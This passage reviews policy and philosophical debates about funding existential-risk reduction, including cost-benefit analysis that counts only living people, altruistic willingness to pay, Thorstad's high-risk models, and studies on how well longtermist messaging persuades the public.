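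The "fifth" is only an illustration. VSL studies can't supply the real figure because they measure what people pay to avoid death. Even an accurate figure would cover only the decades that living people would spend under AI control. If the loss of control were permanent, everyone born later would suffer it too.

A strict rule of counting only people already alive would cause problems over much shorter periods. *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter* gives the example of a project to help the people who will live on a floodplain in 2042. None of the children under 15 who will live there exist yet, so the rule would not count them. This is a good reason not to make the rule official policy, though Shulman and Thornley don't propose doing so.

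### How much safety a cost-benefit limit gives up

A government that follows cost-benefit analysis will reject measures that cost more than they are worth to living people, even if later generations would gain. Counting later generations could greatly increase spending. In Jones's model, adding one future generation raised the optimal budget from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. Shulman and Thornley argue that counting them would improve safety only slightly, because the best measures are worth funding either way and further spending achieves much less. AI safety research, for example, is a cheap way to save living people and also one of the best ways to protect later generations.

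Their own figures give this claim some support. On the cautious values, a government should pay up to $646 billion to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A measure that fails the test costs more than that for the same reduction, so a longtermist government that spent another $1 trillion on such measures would lower the risk by less than 0.16 points.

Later spending also achieves less because measures overlap. In Shulman and Thornley's example, there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that an outbreak of that size becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratory research would halve the first probability, and early detection of new pathogens would halve the second. Either measure alone would lower the total risk by half a percentage point. Once the government has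 adopted one, adding the other would lower it by only a quarter of a point.

The arithmetic is right for measures that act on successive steps towards the same disaster. It applies much less to measures against separate dangers, since better pathogen detection does little to reduce the benefit of AI safety research. Some measures reinforce each other. For example, a pause in AI development achieves more if researchers have the funding to use the time well.

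Both measures in the example would probably pass, because on the cautious values Americans would gain about $2.9 trillion from cutting the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. So the example also doesn't show that the second measure should go unfunded.

### Paying for what later generations need

Refuges would still fail a test that counts only lives saved now. Shulman and Thornley would justify them by also counting altruistic willingness to pay, which is what citizens would give to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans would give an average of $5 each a year, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on goods that mainly help later generations. Shulman and Thornley think this would be enough to build extensive refuges.

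The idea comes from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that people are worse off when their moral commitments are violated, and that regulators should count this loss. American officials have sometimes done so. When the Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to public buildings, it noted that the rule would be worthwhile even if people who do not use wheelchairs would pay only pennies each for others to have access. To justify a rule on prisons, the department also estimated what Americans would pay to prevent rape. In 1989 a federal appeals court struck down a method of measuring environmental damage because it ignored the value people place on knowing that wilderness exists.

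One objection is that people who care about others' benefits usually care about others' costs too, so the two would cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations will not have to pay for the refuges we build. That is true if governments pay with taxes, but less so if they borrow. Another objection is that people who want refuges could donate to a charity. But many people will contribute only if they know others will, and taxes can guarantee that.

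The $5 is an assumption and could be too high or too low. The method also gives later generations only as much weight as present citizens choose to give them, so if Americans would pay nothing for refuges, it would give those generations no weight. Shulman and Thornley accept this, and think longtermists should try to persuade people to pay more.

### The overshoot argument

Shulman and Thornley think governments can't base their policy on the best-known longtermist argument, because it "overshoots". It starts from the premise that losing all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, and this premise can justify almost any sacrifice now for a tiny reduction in risk.

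Bostrom's calculation, which Thorstad (2023) discusses in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, shows how extreme the sacrifice could be. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of losing them all by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, that is worth $700 trillion, or more than twenty years of American output. Among Americans alive today, the same reduction would save about three lives in expectation, worth $23 million.

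A government that took the larger figure seriously might build underground colonies and permanently cut their residents off from the world, or pay scientists high salaries not to work on risky technologies. To afford this, it might raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and keep it. A cost-benefit policy avoids this problem because citizens' willingness to pay sets its limits.

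Shulman and Thornley therefore want longtermists to commit to asking governments only for policies that pass a cost-benefit test, which counts citizens' altruistic willingness to pay. Longtermists could still try to change what people are willing to pay for, but they should not lobby for more than that, even in private or after governments have funded everything that passes. This commitment would respect other citizens' preferences. It would also help build trust, since people who suspect that longtermists would impose heavy burdens if they gained power may shut them out altogether. Shulman and Thornley compare this to Derek Parfit's case of a stranded hitchhiker, whom a driver will rescue only if the driver believes the hitchhiker will pay later.

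A movement with no formal membership can't easily make such a promise, because nobody can bind the people who join it later. Writing the limit into statutes and executive orders, as Shulman and Thornley suggest, would be more credible, since it would bind the government whoever was lobbying it.

### Ord's objection

Ord disagreed with the overshoot argument when he read a draft. Someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live without demanding unlimited sacrifice from the present generation, just as they can believe that people matter equally wherever they were born without giving away everything they own. Many moral views limit what governments may ask of people. Others don't depend on adding up future lives, and treat extinction as especially bad because it would break a partnership between generations. Ord's own proposal was modest. He wanted the world to spend at least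 a hundred times as much on existential risk, more than it spends on ice cream, and perhaps eventually 1% of its output.

He also denied that appealing to the interests of future people is undemocratic. Voters elect leaders to act on their ideals as well as their interests, and we admire some leaders, such as those who ended slavery, for moving ahead of public opinion. He doubted that cost-benefit analysis alone would justify enough funding, because the programme passed only narrowly on the cautious values and its less effective parts might not pass.

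Thornley agreed that some longtermist arguments do not overshoot, but said they don't tell a government where to stop, because they don't specify how much a measure must lower the risk for each billion dollars it costs. He also accepted that longtermists may argue from the interests of future people. Cost-benefit analysis was meant to decide which measures governments fund, and advocates could use other reasons to win support for them. On the numbers, he noted that the assumptions were cautious and added a less cautious estimate to the chapter.

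After this exchange, the disagreement is fairly small. Ord is right that few longtermists want the extreme policies, so the overshoot argument is mainly a warning about one line of reasoning. But Thornley's reply shows that cost-benefit analysis has a practical advantage. It can help an official decide whether to approve a particular project, while a target of 1% of output only sets a total budget.

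### Why high risk can make the distant future matter less

Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives depends on humanity surviving for a billion years. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep its risk of extinction to about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* examines how such a high risk affects the value of mitigation.

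In the simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

If r is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

If we remove a fraction f of this century's risk without affecting later risks, the gain is f × v, whatever the value of r. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%, because the larger cut is more likely to save humanity this century, but the future it saves is shorter by the same proportion. For a fixed absolute cut, mitigation is more valuable when the risk is lower. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5 centuries when the risk is 0.2%, but 0.005 centuries when it is 20%.

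This changes if the danger is temporary. The table shows Thorstad's results for removing a tenth of this century's risk when risk starts at 20% per century and then falls permanently.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 2.8 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
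| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 26.9 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die during the year anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

He doubts that the danger will pass quickly. Humanity might become wiser, richer societies might spend more on safety, or people might settle other planets, but he thinks none of these would reduce the risk as much as longtermists need. For example, a few colonists on Mars probably would not stop a superintelligent system that had taken control of Earth. However, he sets aside the possibility that AI will end the danger by protecting humanity from later threats. This is a large gap for AI risk, because some longtermists expect a safe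 superintelligence to do that. If they are right, the first column of the table may even be too pessimistic.

A 20% risk per century adds about 0.22% a year to the discount rate. At that rate, even someone with no time preference should give welfare a thousand years away only about 11% of the weight of welfare today. Thorstad suggests that critics of longtermism could rely on this risk instead of on time preference, which many philosophers reject.

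The case from present lives is hardly affected, because its benefits arrive within decades. A constant 20% risk per century cuts a million-year future from 10,000 expected centuries to four, but it cuts the life expectancy of someone who would otherwise live another 40 years by only about 4%. Thorstad accepts that his arguments do little against measures that are justified by benefits to living people alone. Only a far higher risk would substantially weaken the case from present lives. If the risk stayed at 10% every year, the same person could expect only about nine more years, so surviving this year would be worth about a quarter as much.

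Someone who is pessimistic about AI therefore has a stronger case for reducing the risk based on the lives of people alive today, because there is more risk to remove, but a weaker case based on the distant future unless the danger soon passes.

### Arguing from near-term danger alone

In 2022 several writers advised people worried about AI to leave the distant future out of their public arguments. Most were addressing the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways to do good. Members had often introduced AI risk through longtermism.

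Neel Nanda (2022), an AI safety researcher, argued in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* that it was enough to show that AI had at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, or that engineered disease had at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10 to 20%. Nanda did not consider himself a longtermist and gave people alive now more weight than distant generations, but he thought this made almost no difference to what he should work on. He also recognized that a movement built around specific dangers might fail to notice the next important problem.

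Two months later the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) gave similar advice in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He told readers under about 50 that "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know". Listeners don't need to accept a disputed philosophy to take this warning seriously. Those who object will probably question whether the danger is real, which is the point most worth discussing. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* also argued that existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas".

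In a reply to Alexander's post, the philosopher William MacAskill agreed that catastrophic risk would deserve far more attention even if only the next 20 years mattered. He still preferred to promote longtermism alongside concern about that risk. He argued that people who join the effort because of a near-term danger might leave if AI progress slows, and that they might overlook the possibility that AI works as intended but its owners use it to entrench bad values permanently. He also feared that some people who cared only about the present generation would decide that the benefits of advanced AI were worth the risk and try to speed it up. Bostrom's calculations, published four years later, show how someone could reach that conclusion by counting only the interests of living people.

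Eli Lifland argued in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) that near-term danger may also be too weak a reason to put AI first. Alexander calculated that a one in a million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which the best global health charities could save for $30 million. At that price, $10 billion of AI safety spending would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 3,000 to do as much good for people alive today as those charities would. The same spending would pass the American cost-benefit test, counting only living Americans, if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 94,000.

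A reader of Lifland's post added that after the first billion dollars, further spending on existential risk probably does 10 to 100 times less good per dollar. A donor who counts only present people could then reasonably prefer to fund malaria nets.

### What persuades people

In his reply, MacAskill cited tests by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in which messages about longtermism and existential risk did about equally well with educated members of the public. AI came last among roughly ten risks that people wanted the government to prepare for.

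In November 2024 Rethink Priorities published three larger pilot studies. In one, roughly 2,100 American adults rated how much they liked various ideas after seeing the name, a description or both. Longtermism was the least liked in every version. In another, about 1,200 British adults rated AI safety, pandemic preparedness and reducing global catastrophic risk highest, and longtermism lowest by a wide margin. Rethink Priorities estimated that in a direct choice, about 70% of people would prefer even the second least popular idea to longtermism.

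The remaining study gave about 1,400 Americans either a moderate or a more controversial description of each cause. For AI, the moderate description was about making it safe through research and regulation, while the other mentioned human extinction. People generally liked the controversial descriptions less. For pandemics, however, they liked both equally, even though one mentioned the destruction of humanity.

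These studies support Alexander's and Nanda's advice about labels, but they measured what people liked, and someone can like an idea without wanting to pay for it. The description of longtermism was also more abstract than the others and mentioned effects "hundreds or thousands of years away", so people might like a better description more. Intuition is a poor guide here, since prediction markets on the results were wrong on four of six comparisons.

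Another experiment suggests that people can come to care about the distant future quite easily. Parfit thought that a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would prevent all later generations from existing. In a 2019 study that Shulman and Thornley cite, only 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. That figure rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life now.

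Many people seem to share longtermists' concern for future generations once they think about it, even if they dislike the word "longtermist". The study did not measure how much they would pay, and a judgement made just after a prompt may not last. But the findings give Shulman and Thornley some reason to hope that advocates can raise altruistic willingness to pay.

### What officials would need

Ord suspected that cost-benefit analysis persuades civil servants but bores most politicians and voters. If he is right, advocates may need different arguments for different audiences, which Thornley's reply allows.

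Since the Reagan administration, executive orders have required American agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations. Courts have struck down rules because agencies took too little account of those costs and benefits, and in 2015 the Supreme Court indicated that agencies may not impose costs that greatly exceed the benefits. These requirements would apply to a rule that companies must test AI systems before release, but Congress can fund safety research without meeting them.

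To justify a testing rule by the catastrophes it might prevent, an agency would need to estimate how much the rule lowers the risk. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which a US Senate committee approved in 2022, would provide part of the evidence. It calls for a committee of government agencies to study such risks, and for a detailed assessment for Congress that includes experts' estimates. But if the rule delayed AI, the agency would also have to estimate the harm from waiting, which depends on the discount rate.
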